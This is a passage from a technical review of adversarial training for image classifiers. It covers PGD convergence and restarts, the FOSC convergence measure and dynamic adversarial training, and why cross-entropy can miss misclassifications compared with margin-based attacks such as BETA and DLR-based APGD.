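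Mądry and colleagues inferred from the clustering that PGD is close to the best an attack can do with gradients alone. They called it a "universal" first-order adversary and conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find significantly better maxima. If so, training against PGD should protect against all gradient-based attacks. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses could exist.

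The number of restarts indicates how isolated such a maximum would have to be. If none of 100,000 random starts leads to a higher loss, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points do. That is strong evidence about what PGD will find on that image, but it doesn't rule out a maximum that PGD can't reach from any starting point. All the runs also choose steps in the same way, so a weakness in that method could keep every run below the maximum by a similar amount. The evidence is further limited by the small sample of ten images.

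There is evidence that better perturbations existed for some images. On the group's own MNIST model, accuracy was 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and a single start. It fell to 90.4% with 20 starts, and to 89.3% with 20 starts and 100 steps. This is consistent with the clustering, because a small difference in loss is enough to change the prediction for an image near the decision boundary. Small differences between restarts can therefore change robust accuracy by several points.

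Croce and Hein later attacked the same group's MNIST model. Their self-adjusting PGD left accuracy at 90.57%, but the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 88.56%. This result doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients, but it shows that an attack can follow the gradient until the loss stops rising and still miss errors that a random search finds.

### Different images level off at different losses

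The agreement between restarts applies to each image separately. Wang, Ma and colleagues plotted the loss during PGD for 20 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, on a network they had trained with ten steps of size $\epsilon/4$. Each image's loss rose and then stabilised, but the final values varied widely between images. Over the same steps, FOSC, their convergence measure, fell towards zero for every image.

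The two experiments suggest that the level at which the loss settles depends much more on the image than on the starting point, as one would expect if the attacks had mostly converged. For example, a model may still recognise a clear picture of a ship after the worst perturbation PGD can find, with a final loss of 0.1, while its loss on a blurred picture of a cat ends at 3. Neither value shows whether the attack stopped early or found the true maximum.

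Training logs usually average all of these losses. Suppose two models are each attacked on ten images in a two-class problem. With only two classes, a model misclassifies an image exactly when its loss on that image is above 0.69.

| Final losses on the ten images | Average loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of 0.3 and two of 5.0 | 1.24 | 80% |
| Five of 0.3 and five of 2.18 | 1.24 | 50% |

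The average can also be misleading when a stronger attack replaces a weaker one. If the stronger attack raises the two 5.0 losses to 7.0, the first model's average rises from 1.24 to 1.64, but its accuracy stays at 80% because it was already getting those two images wrong. If the attack instead raises three of the 0.3 losses to 0.7, the average rises only to 1.36, but accuracy falls to 50%. A histogram of the losses would show the difference clearly with almost no extra computation, since the attack already computes a loss for every image.

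### How the perturbation limit changes the losses

A larger $\epsilon$ lets the attack change each image more, but the loss doesn't rise equally for all images. In a linear model with two classes, the loss on an image is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score in favour of the correct class, and the worst perturbation lowers every image's score by the same amount. If that amount is 1, the loss on an easy image with a score of 6 rises from 0.002 to 0.007, while the loss on a hard image with a score of 0.5 rises from 0.47 to 0.97. Nearly all of the increase in average loss comes from the hard image, even though the attack moved both equally far towards the boundary.

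Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found the same pattern in deep networks. They trained CIFAR-10 models at attack limits of 0, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 and compared the 10,000 hardest training images with the 10,000 easiest, ranked by how often models misclassified them during training. The distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct label, which can't exceed about 1.41, stayed small for the easy images at every limit but grew considerably for the hard ones as the limit increased. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, so the gap in loss could be wider. However, they trained a separate model at each limit, so the comparison mixes the effect of a stronger attack with the effect of training against it. The hard images also matter for overfitting later in training.

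The size of $\epsilon$ may also affect how closely restarts agree. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved that, on a two-layer network with random weights, gradient ascent is very likely to get close to a local maximum in a reasonable number of steps if $\epsilon$ and the step size are small enough. It then converges to one if the step size shrinks suitably. They also found that the local maxima were more concentrated when the inputs and $\epsilon$ were scaled down together, and suggest that this partly explains the clustering that Mądry and colleagues saw. But the theory covers untrained networks, a squared-error loss and a limit on the total length of the perturbation, not on each pixel. A trained network can be much less regular. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show in *SORA* that when a model has overfitted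 to a single-step attack, its accuracy under FGSM can drop at 2/255 and recover at 6/255, so a larger perturbation in the same direction can do less harm.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) studied the loss as a function of the weights, whereas the discussion so far has fixed the weights and varied the input. Its simplest example has one input $x = 1$, one weight $\theta$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. Without an attack, the loss falls steadily as $\theta$ becomes more negative. An attack with $\epsilon = 0.6$ can reduce the input only to 0.4, so a negative weight still lowers the loss, though more slowly. With $\epsilon = 1.2$, the attack can change the input to −0.2, so a negative weight raises the loss. The best weight is then zero, which gives a loss of 0.69 and a model that ignores its input.

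They found a milder form of this problem in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, models trained with a larger $\epsilon$ moved away from their initial weights more slowly in the first 2,000 updates, and in some cases training failed and the model gave the same answer for every image. The attack loss in the training log is then also flat, but for a different reason than in a single attack. The model's output doesn't depend on the input, so if it gives all ten classes equal probability, no perturbation can raise the loss above 2.30.

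## Measuring how well the attack has converged

An attack's loss can stop rising because the attack has found a maximum or because its steps are too coarse to get any closer to one. Wang, Ma and colleagues proposed the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which uses the gradient to estimate how much more the attack could raise the loss within the allowed range. It is computed separately for each attacked image and is zero when, to first order, no allowed change would raise the loss.

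Let $\delta$ be the current perturbation and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x+\delta$. FOSC compares $\delta$ with the best alternative perturbation $\delta'$, on the assumption that the gradient stays the same throughout the allowed range:

$$c(\delta) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle \delta' - \delta,\; g\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two vectors pixel by pixel and adds up the results. Only $\langle \delta', g\rangle$ depends on $\delta'$, and it is largest when every pixel moves the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. Its value is then $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, which is the L1 norm $\|g\|_1$. This gives:

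$$c(\delta) = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle \delta, g\rangle = \sum_i |g_i|\,\big(\epsilon - \delta_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\big)$$

In the sum on the right, each pixel contributes the size of its gradient times the distance it could still move in the direction that raises the loss. No contribution can be negative, so FOSC can't be negative either.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, the limit is 8 (in units of 1/255) and the gradient is (0.03, −0.01). The first term is 8 × 0.04 = 0.32. For the perturbation (8, 4), the inner product is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20, so FOSC is 0.12. All of that 0.12 comes from the second pixel, which could still move 12 units downwards, adding 0.01 to the loss per unit. For the perturbation (8, −8), the inner product is 0.32 and FOSC is zero.

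The gradient at (8, −8) is not zero, although the attack can't use it to increase the loss any further. The length of the gradient is therefore a poor measure of convergence when perturbations have a limit. FOSC adapts the Frank–Wolfe gap, a measure from 1956 that accounts for the limit. FOSC is zero if the gradient is zero or if every pixel with a nonzero gradient is already at its limit in the direction of that gradient. PGD computes the gradient at every step anyway, so tracking FOSC adds little computation.

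FOSC has a target of zero for every image and every model, but the loss has no fixed target, because its maximum differs from image to image and changes whenever the weights do. If the loss at (8, 4) is 1.5, the attack might be finished or only halfway to the maximum. Finding out which would require solving the same maximization problem that the attack is meant to solve.

### FOSC and the robustness of finished models

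To check that FOSC reflects the strength of an attack, Wang, Ma and colleagues trained their small CIFAR-10 network against ten steps of $\epsilon/4$ and attacked the test images in the same way. They sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy fell and average loss rose almost linearly as FOSC decreased. Since loss and FOSC agree here, the result doesn't favour either. The experiment also compares different images on one model, whereas a practitioner wants to compare models.

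In the step-size experiment, the loss distributions were almost the same across settings, but the FOSC values of the two most robust settings, $\epsilon/2$ and $\epsilon/4$, were more concentrated near zero. Wang, Ma and colleagues conclude from this that FOSC is a more reliable indicator of final robustness than the loss.

The formula shows why FOSC could detect a weakness in the $\epsilon/8$ setting. If that model trained with ten steps rather than 20, then with a random start and constant gradient signs, pixels would stop an average of $0.14\epsilon$ short of the edge they were moving towards. FOSC would be about 14% of $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, provided that the size of a pixel's gradient is unrelated to its starting point. Ten steps of $\epsilon/4$ would bring FOSC to zero. If the $\epsilon/8$ model trained with 20 steps, its higher FOSC must come from gradients that changed sign during the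 attack.

Wang, Ma and colleagues also tracked FOSC during training for the $\epsilon/4$ and $\epsilon/8$ models. In both, it was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, which they took as a sign that the models overfit to strong attacks early in training. Another possible reason is that when a model has learned little, its output changes only slightly with its input. Its gradients are then small, which makes FOSC small however far the pixels are from their limits.

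They tested their explanation by replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of the 120 epochs. The finished model was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. Late in training, over 35% of training images had FOSC below 0.1, compared with under 30% when PGD was used throughout. This is good evidence that a weak attack early in training does no harm on this network, and may help. It is weaker evidence for FOSC as an indicator, because the same change improved both robustness and FOSC, and either could have improved without the other. In both runs, most attacked images at that stage still had FOSC above 0.1, outside the range in which the near-linear relation was found.

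### Dynamic adversarial training

These findings led Wang, Ma and colleagues to a method that starts with weak attacks and strengthens them according to a schedule. In epoch $t$, the attack on an image stops once its FOSC has fallen to a threshold:

$$c_t = \max\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\; 0\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, $c_{\max}$ is 0.5 and $T'$ is 100, so the threshold is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero for the last 20 epochs. The algorithm runs up to ten PGD steps. After each step, it computes each image's FOSC and freezes the images that have reached the threshold. The printed pseudocode appears to reverse this test, which would freeze the images that haven't reached the threshold, but the text and the comment beside the line agree with the description here.

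An earlier method, *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018), also moves from weak to strong attacks, but by increasing the number of PGD steps. It begins with clean images, on the argument that a model trained against a strong attack from the start overfits to that attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues object that the number of steps is a poor measure of strength because extra steps can overshoot. They found that FOSC values at a given epoch of curriculum training varied widely, so the same number of steps had produced both weak and strong examples.

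The table gives the three methods' accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack here takes 30 PGD steps on a margin-based loss.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Standard PGD | 66.31 | 48.65 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Small | Curriculum | 72.40 | 50.47 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
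| Small | Dynamic | 72.17 | 52.81 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| Wide | Standard PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide | Curriculum | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Wide | Dynamic | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

Dynamic training gains 2.4 points over standard training against 20-step PGD on the small network and 2.9 on the wide one. The gains are larger against FGSM, at 4.2 and 7.4 points, but only 0.9 and 0.5 against Carlini–Wagner. Because the gains vary this much with the attack, they may be partly specific to attacks that use cross-entropy. On MNIST, where standard training already reaches 90.62% accuracy against 20-step PGD, dynamic training reaches 91.27%.

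On the small network, if an image that the model misclassifies when clean also counts as a failure under attack, the standard model withstands 20-step PGD on 60% of the images it initially classifies correctly, and the dynamic model on 59%. The dynamic model's higher robust accuracy thus comes from correctly classifying more clean images, not from resisting the attack on a larger share of them. On the wide network, this share rises from 52% to 57%. But the baseline there has the same clean, FGSM and PGD accuracies that Mądry and colleagues published for their own model, so it was probably not retrained, and other differences in training could account for part of the gain.

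Wang, Ma and colleagues also tested the small models with adversarial examples made on a separately trained ResNet-50, a larger network. The dynamic model classified 72.02% of the PGD examples correctly and the standard model 65.60%. Both figures are within a percentage point of the models' clean accuracy. The transferred examples therefore had little effect on accuracy, and the test provides little evidence about robustness.

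These results date from 2019, before AutoAttack existed and before researchers routinely stopped training at the epoch with the best robustness. Each small model trained for the full 120 epochs. Early stopping might have improved the standard model more than the dynamic one, and the Carlini–Wagner results suggest that AutoAttack might have narrowed the gap further.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* criticises both curriculum and dynamic training for having no principled way to decide when the attack should become harder. Wang, Ma and colleagues concede that their linear schedule for dynamic training is just one that worked. The alternative method stops each attack soon after it fools the model, so the attacks become harder automatically as the model improves. On a wide network trained at a limit of 8/255, this method reached 46.13% accuracy under 20-step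 PGD, below the 48.70% reported for dynamic training. It exceeded that figure only when trained at 16/255, where it reached 49.86%. The comparison copies the dynamic training figure from the 2019 paper rather than measuring it again, so it isn't an independent test of dynamic training.

### The convergence theorem and its error floor

If the attack finds only approximate maxima, the weight updates follow a slightly wrong gradient. Wang, Ma and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average worst-case loss on the training data, and let $\bar c$ be an upper limit on the FOSC of the examples used in training. With a suitable learning rate and enough updates $T$, the theorem states:

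$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta^t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2K^2\,\bar c}{\mu}$$

The left side is the average squared length of the gradient of $J$, which is zero where no small change to the weights would reduce $J$ to first order. In the first term on the right, $\sigma$ measures the noise from training on batches, $\Delta$ is how far $J$ starts above its minimum, and $M$ limits how quickly the gradient of $J$ can change. Quadrupling the number of updates halves this term.

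The second term is an error floor, which longer training doesn't reduce. It depends on how sensitive the weight gradient is to changes in the input ($K$) and how sharply the loss curves downwards in the input ($\mu$). The squared distance between the perturbation found and the worst one is at most $\bar c/\mu$, so the error in the weight gradient is at most $K\sqrt{\bar c/\mu}$. Cutting FOSC to a quarter therefore halves this bound and lowers the floor to a quarter.

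The theorem doesn't explain why dynamic training should work better than standard training. Its floor is lowest when FOSC is low in every epoch, which is an argument against starting with weak attacks. Setting the threshold to zero doesn't bring the floor to zero, because the attack stops after ten steps whether or not it has converged. Late in dynamic training, only a little over 40% of the examples had FOSC below 0.1. Even a floor of zero would guarantee only that training converges, not that the loss is low or that the model is robust on new images.

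The proof also assumes that the loss is locally strongly concave in the input, meaning it forms a single rounded hill over the allowed range, with exactly one maximum. In the restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran, the loss dipped between the separate maxima they found, which can't happen on a concave function. Wang, Ma and colleagues themselves describe the problem as nonconcave in general. They justify the assumption by a connection to distributionally robust optimisation, which protects against shifts in the whole data distribution, but they don't measure the curvature of their networks.

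Even without that evidence, the assumption can be shown to fail for many networks. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so it never curves downwards. In a network made only of linear layers, max-pooling and ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, the logits are linear in the input within each of many small regions. The loss is therefore convex within each region, so it can't be strongly concave over any allowed range, however small. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that dynamic training helped less at a limit of 2/255, and suggested that the problem becomes more concave as the range shrinks. For these networks, a better explanation is that the loss becomes closer to linear, which also makes the maximum easy to find.

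The proof also relies on strong concavity to ensure that there is only one maximum, so that the worst perturbation and the gradient of $J$ change gradually as the weights change. Without strong concavity, there can be several maxima, and the worst perturbation can switch suddenly from one to another. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that the gradient of the adversarial loss can fail to be Lipschitz continuous at some points, which means that no constant limits how quickly it changes there. The theorem therefore shows how an attack's errors could carry over into training, but it isn't a guarantee for the networks in the experiments.

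### When a low FOSC is misleading

FOSC is proportional to the size of the gradient. If the gradient in the two-pixel example were a hundred times smaller, the perturbation (8, 4) would have a FOSC of 0.0012 instead of 0.12, although the second pixel would still be at the wrong end of its range. When a model's gradients have nearly vanished, an attack can therefore have a low FOSC even if it has achieved almost nothing.

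Confident models can have very small gradients. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, so a model that is 99.99% sure of the correct answer has a gradient 5,000 times smaller than one that is 50% sure, if all else is equal. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) identifies near-zero cross-entropy as a common reason that attacks fail on models that aren't robust, because it makes the computed gradients inaccurate. This is a form of gradient masking, which FOSC alone can't distinguish from a successful attack.

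Dividing FOSC by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ would remove the effect of scale. The result would be 0 for a converged attack, 1 for an unaltered image and 2 for a perturbation with every pixel at the wrong edge. In the two-pixel example, it would be 0.375 for (8, 4) however small the gradient was. But the correction would not help if the gradient were too small to compute accurately or pointed away from the adversarial examples.

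The formula can also make a converged attack look unfinished. It allows every pixel to move by $\epsilon$ in both directions, but a black pixel can't become any darker. If darkening it would increase the loss and the attack keeps pixels within the valid range, the pixel stays where it is and still adds to FOSC. This matters most for the black-and-white digits of MNIST.

Even with healthy gradients, a FOSC of zero shows only that the attack has reached a stationary point. In a one-dimensional example from Gowal and colleagues, an attack that climbs to the wrong end of the allowed range has a FOSC of zero even though it misses the error. If the loss were concave, FOSC would limit how much loss the attack had missed, but in practice the loss is not concave.

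The evidence linking FOSC to final robustness is also narrow. It comes mainly from tests of a few step sizes and step counts on one small network, and from the comparison of standard, curriculum and dynamic training, where the order of late FOSC values broadly matches the order of robustness. In each case, FOSC was measured on examples that the training attack generated from training images. Measured this way, FOSC can show that the training attack converged poorly, but not that the model failed to generalise.

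### Later uses of FOSC

Several later methods use the falling threshold. *AdAUC* (2022) uses it for datasets where some classes are much rarer than others. The aim there is to maximise AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

*DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) applied the threshold to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method keeps CLIP's original weights fixed and trains small added matrices on a few examples per class. On Caltech101, a dataset of object photographs, accuracy under PGD was 72.86%, compared with 61.01% for fine-tuning against ordinary PGD. On Oxford Pets, the figures were 44.45% and 3.24%, but the ordinary PGD model had collapsed and classified only 4.80% of clean images correctly. The larger gain there therefore came from avoiding a failure in training rather than improving on a working defence.

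Umrajkar also added a loss term that keeps the model's representations of clean and attacked images similar, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the FOSC schedule. The evaluation used only PGD attacks. Umrajkar fairly describes the work as a proof of concept.

FOSC has also served as a warning sign of unstable training. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that it jumped in unstable runs while accuracy under ten-step PGD barely changed. They interpreted a low FOSC value as a sign of little gradient masking, but this holds only if the gradients haven't vanished.

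Evidence on how well FOSC predicts robustness across many models is harder to find. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses the name FOSC for a different quantity, the average length of the input gradient. On ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, the rankings by this quantity and by robustness to AutoAttack had a Kendall correlation of 0.54, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. This quantity ignores where the pixels are within their allowed range, so the result doesn't show whether the measure of Wang, Ma and colleagues would predict robustness better or worse.

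A much larger study by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 models and compared many measures with the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. The measures included the length of the input gradient but not FOSC. Among models with similar PGD loss on the training data, gradient length on clean images correlated most strongly with the gap. The Kendall correlation was −0.35, meaning that models with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps.

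This gives some reason to doubt that a low FOSC is a good sign when it comes from small gradients rather than from pixels at their limits. The evidence is only modest, because FOSC uses the gradient on attacked images, where the correlation was only −0.12. Testing this directly would require reporting the gradient length and the remaining distance separately, since FOSC combines them.

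## Why cross-entropy can misjudge misclassification

Even a fully converged attack can miss a misclassification. PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, and with three or more classes, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may leave the prediction correct even though another allowed perturbation would change it. A low enough loss guarantees a low error rate, but the loss on test images is usually too high for this guarantee to be of much use.

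### What a low loss guarantees

Every misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, because the correct class has at most half of the probability. Correct predictions can't offset this, because cross-entropy is never negative. Averaging over the data gives:

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

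Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves for two classes and a wide family of losses that the robust error is at most the average worst-case loss divided by the loss at a score of zero. For the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the loss at zero is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An average worst-case loss of 0.1 therefore limits the robust error to about 14%, and an average of 0.5 limits it to about 72%. Above 0.69, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee.

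A loss from a training log gives a weaker guarantee because it applies only to the attack and images that produced it. The final training losses reported by Mądry and colleagues limit the error on training images to about 3% for the wide PGD-trained network and 1.7% for the standard-width FGSM network, each under its own training attack. Neither bound held on test images under PGD.

A high average loss doesn't imply a high error rate either, partly because correct predictions can have high losses. With $K$ classes, the correct class can be the top prediction with a probability just above $1/K$, so a correct prediction can have a loss of almost $\ln K$. The range of ambiguous losses therefore ends at 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for 1,000, and shrinks to a single point for two.

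### When the highest loss is not an error

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example of how this ambiguity can mislead an attack. With ten classes, suppose that two perturbations of the same image produce these probabilities:

| Perturbation | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
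| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | Correct | 2.21 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | Wrong | 0.71 |

Perturbation B fools the model, but an attack that maximises cross-entropy will choose A, because A's loss is three times higher. To see why, write the loss in terms of the differences between logits:

$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y} e^{\,z_j - z_y}\Big)$$

Cross-entropy depends on the logits of every wrong class, while the logit margin depends only on the strongest one. With ten classes, an attack can therefore raise the loss by making all nine wrong classes slightly more likely, without any of them overtaking the correct class.

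Robey and colleagues state the example for any number of classes, but it needs at least three. With two classes, the sum has one term and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the logit margin. This loss falls as the margin grows, so the perturbation with the highest loss also has the lowest margin. If that perturbation doesn't fool the model, no other perturbation in the range will.

The table assumes that both perturbations are available for the same image. Robey and colleagues also construct a complete example, a linear classifier with two input features and three classes. Its scores are $-x_2$ for class 1, $-x_1$ for class 2 and $x_1$ for class 3. The original input is $(0,-1)$, which belongs to class 1, and the attack can move it up to 0.8 in any direction.

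Increasing $x_2$ weakens class 1, while changing $x_1$ strengthens one wrong class at the expense of the other. The cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0. The loss there is 0.97, but the prediction is still correct. At $(0.57,-0.43)$, the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the model wrongly predicts class 3, but the loss is only 0.92. More steps or restarts would not help an attack that maximises cross-entropy here, because the correctly classified point $(0,-0.2)$ is the true maximum.

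### The scale of the logits

Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same positive number never changes which class has the highest score, so the model makes the same decision on every possible input and its true robust accuracy stays the same. Its cross-entropy loss, however, changes. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the loss is 0.41. It falls to 0.05 if the logits are three times as large and rises to 1.00 if they are a tenth as large.

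Two models with different robustness can therefore have the same worst-case loss. Suppose that on a two-class problem, after the worst perturbation, model A has a margin of 1 on 80% of the inputs and −1 on the rest, while model B has a margin of 1 on 70% and −1 on the rest. Their average losses are 0.51 and 0.61. Multiplying model A's logits by about 2.76 raises its average loss to 0.61, because the loss on its errors grows by more than the loss on its correct predictions falls, but its robust accuracy is still ten percentage points higher. The size of the margin also depends on the scale of the logits, since multiplying them by three triples it, and only the margin's sign stays the same.

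With three or more classes, the scale of the logits can also change which perturbation the attack finds. If the logits in the three-class example were three times as large, the cross-entropy would be highest near $(0.54,-0.41)$, where the model is wrong. The larger scale makes the strongest wrong class dominate the sum, so maximising the loss becomes more like minimising the margin. But larger logits also make the model more confident, which can make its gradients on correctly classified inputs too small for an attack to use.

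In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) show how much the scale of the logits can affect measured robustness. One of their text classifiers was DeBERTa, a language model that they trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. Without retraining it, they divided its logits by a small constant, called a temperature, which raised its average confidence on clean reviews from 97.08% to 99.98%. They then attacked both versions with Textfooler, which replaces words.

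| Version of the model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under Textfooler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.96 | 17.82 |
| Overconfident | 88.96 | 54.35 |
| Overconfident, attacked after recalibration | 88.96 | 17.82 |

For the last row, they chose a new temperature that minimised the loss on held-out clean reviews, ran the attack on the rescaled model, and tested the resulting texts on the overconfident one. The apparent gain of 36.5 points disappeared. With only two classes, changing the temperature cannot change which texts have the highest loss. The overconfidence had only made those texts harder to find, because the attack was comparing probabilities that were all close to 1.

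Differences in scale can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues found that normalising the gradients during training made models overconfident. One adversarially trained model had 58.02% accuracy under Textfooler, a word-replacement attack, but only 17.73% after recalibration. These percentages may not carry over to images, but anyone comparing losses or robustness across training methods should check that the models' confidence is similar.

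Temperature can change real robustness if it is applied during training, because the weights then adapt to it. In the same study, training at a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under the Textfooler attack from 18.79% to 26.83%, both measured after recalibration.

### An attacker that maximises the margin

Robey and colleagues propose giving the attacker and the classifier different objectives. Their attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), maximises the negative margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. It runs a separate attack for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the highest negative margin. The classifier then trains on that perturbation with cross-entropy as usual. Adversarial training is usually a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the classifier loses, but using two different objectives makes it non-zero-sum.

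If the attacker finds the true maximum of the negative margin and it is positive, the model misclassifies the perturbed input. If the maximum is negative, no perturbation in the allowed range causes an error. Maximising the negative margin is therefore equivalent in theory to looking for an error, but BETA uses gradient ascent and can stop at a local maximum.

They also claim that using cross-entropy for both sides "voids all guarantees" of robustness. This goes too far, because the $\ln 2$ bound is a guarantee that holds whether or not the perturbation with the highest loss causes an error. Their method does tighten the bound, however. If the attacker always finds an error where one exists, the average cross-entropy on its examples, divided by $\ln 2$, is also an upper bound on the robust error, and this average can't exceed the worst-case loss. In the ten-class example, the relevant loss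 would be 0.71 instead of 2.21.

When used to attack nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard, BETA with 30 steps gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's in about a fifth of the time. But the targeted version of Croce and Hein's self-adjusting PGD, which also uses a margin loss, did equally well or slightly better on all nine models with the same number of steps. The results are therefore good evidence for margin losses in general but weaker evidence for BETA in particular. Gowal and colleagues had already proposed attacking each wrong class in turn, although they did not train with that attack.

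In the training experiments, Robey and colleagues trained a moderately sized network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 using ten-step attacks with perturbations limited to 8/255. The table gives the percent test accuracy of the best checkpoint, which they chose on held-out data, and of the last one. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD.

| Training attack | Checkpoint | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
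|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Best | 83.71 | 45.91 | 43.64 | 44.36 |
| PGD | Last | 83.21 | 39.45 | 40.21 | 42.62 |
| BETA | Best | 85.37 | 45.22 | 44.54 | 44.32 |
| BETA | Last | 85.30 | 45.00 | 44.36 | 44.12 |

At their best checkpoints, the PGD and BETA models are about equally robust. By the end of training, the PGD model has lost several points under two of the three attacks, while the BETA model has barely changed. Robey and colleagues conclude that their method, BETA, eliminates robust overfitting, the gradual loss of test robustness late in training, and that this overfitting is caused by the usual practice of using cross-entropy in the attack.

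The last BETA checkpoint is 5.6 points better than the last PGD checkpoint under 40-step PGD, but only 1.5 points better under APGD. Oddly, APGD left the last PGD model's accuracy three points higher than 40-step PGD did, although APGD is normally the stronger attack. The PGD model's lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks falls from 43.64% to 39.45%, while the BETA model's falls from 44.32% to 44.12%. This experiment therefore supports the claim that BETA reduces overfitting.

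The proposed cause is less certain. BETA runs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10, so it differs from PGD in its computation and the variety of its perturbations as well as its loss. A control that used a cross-entropy loss to target each wrong class would have helped to separate these effects. A two-class dataset would be an even cleaner test, because the margin and cross-entropy then have the same maximisers. If PGD training still overfitted there and BETA training did not, a mismatch between the loss and the error could not be the reason. The amount of computation is also a practical obstacle, since a dataset with 1,000 classes would need 999 attacks per image.

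### Attacks that combine both losses

Vanishing gradients are another reason to attack with a margin-based loss instead of cross-entropy. They led Carlini and Wagner to make that change, according to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026). In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), APGD with cross-entropy could not reduce one model's accuracy to zero even at a perturbation limit of 255/255, despite extensive tuning. An attack can turn any image into any other at that limit, so the remaining accuracy reflected a failed search rather than real robustness. The researchers switched to the negative margin.

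AutoAttack uses a margin loss that also removes the effect of scale. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the negative margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j\ne y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying all logits by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the result stays the same.

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) combines the two losses. Its simplest version of APGD uses cross-entropy to compute the first gradient during initialisation, and DLR in the main loop. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The results are for wide networks with the same architecture, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet contains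 small photographs of many kinds of objects.

| Dataset | Classes | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.29 |
| SVHN | 10 | 68.27 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 64.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.81 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 31.28 |

The combined attack beat both single-loss attacks on every dataset and took about as long. The targeted attack was slightly stronger but took about seven times as long on CIFAR-10. Reversing the order of the losses made the combined attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 69.55% on CIFAR-10. Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy gives good initial gradients and that DLR is better for the rest of the attack. An improved version of the combined attack, which spends its first few steps pushing away from an unlikely class, lowered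 accuracy to 67.44% on CIFAR-10.

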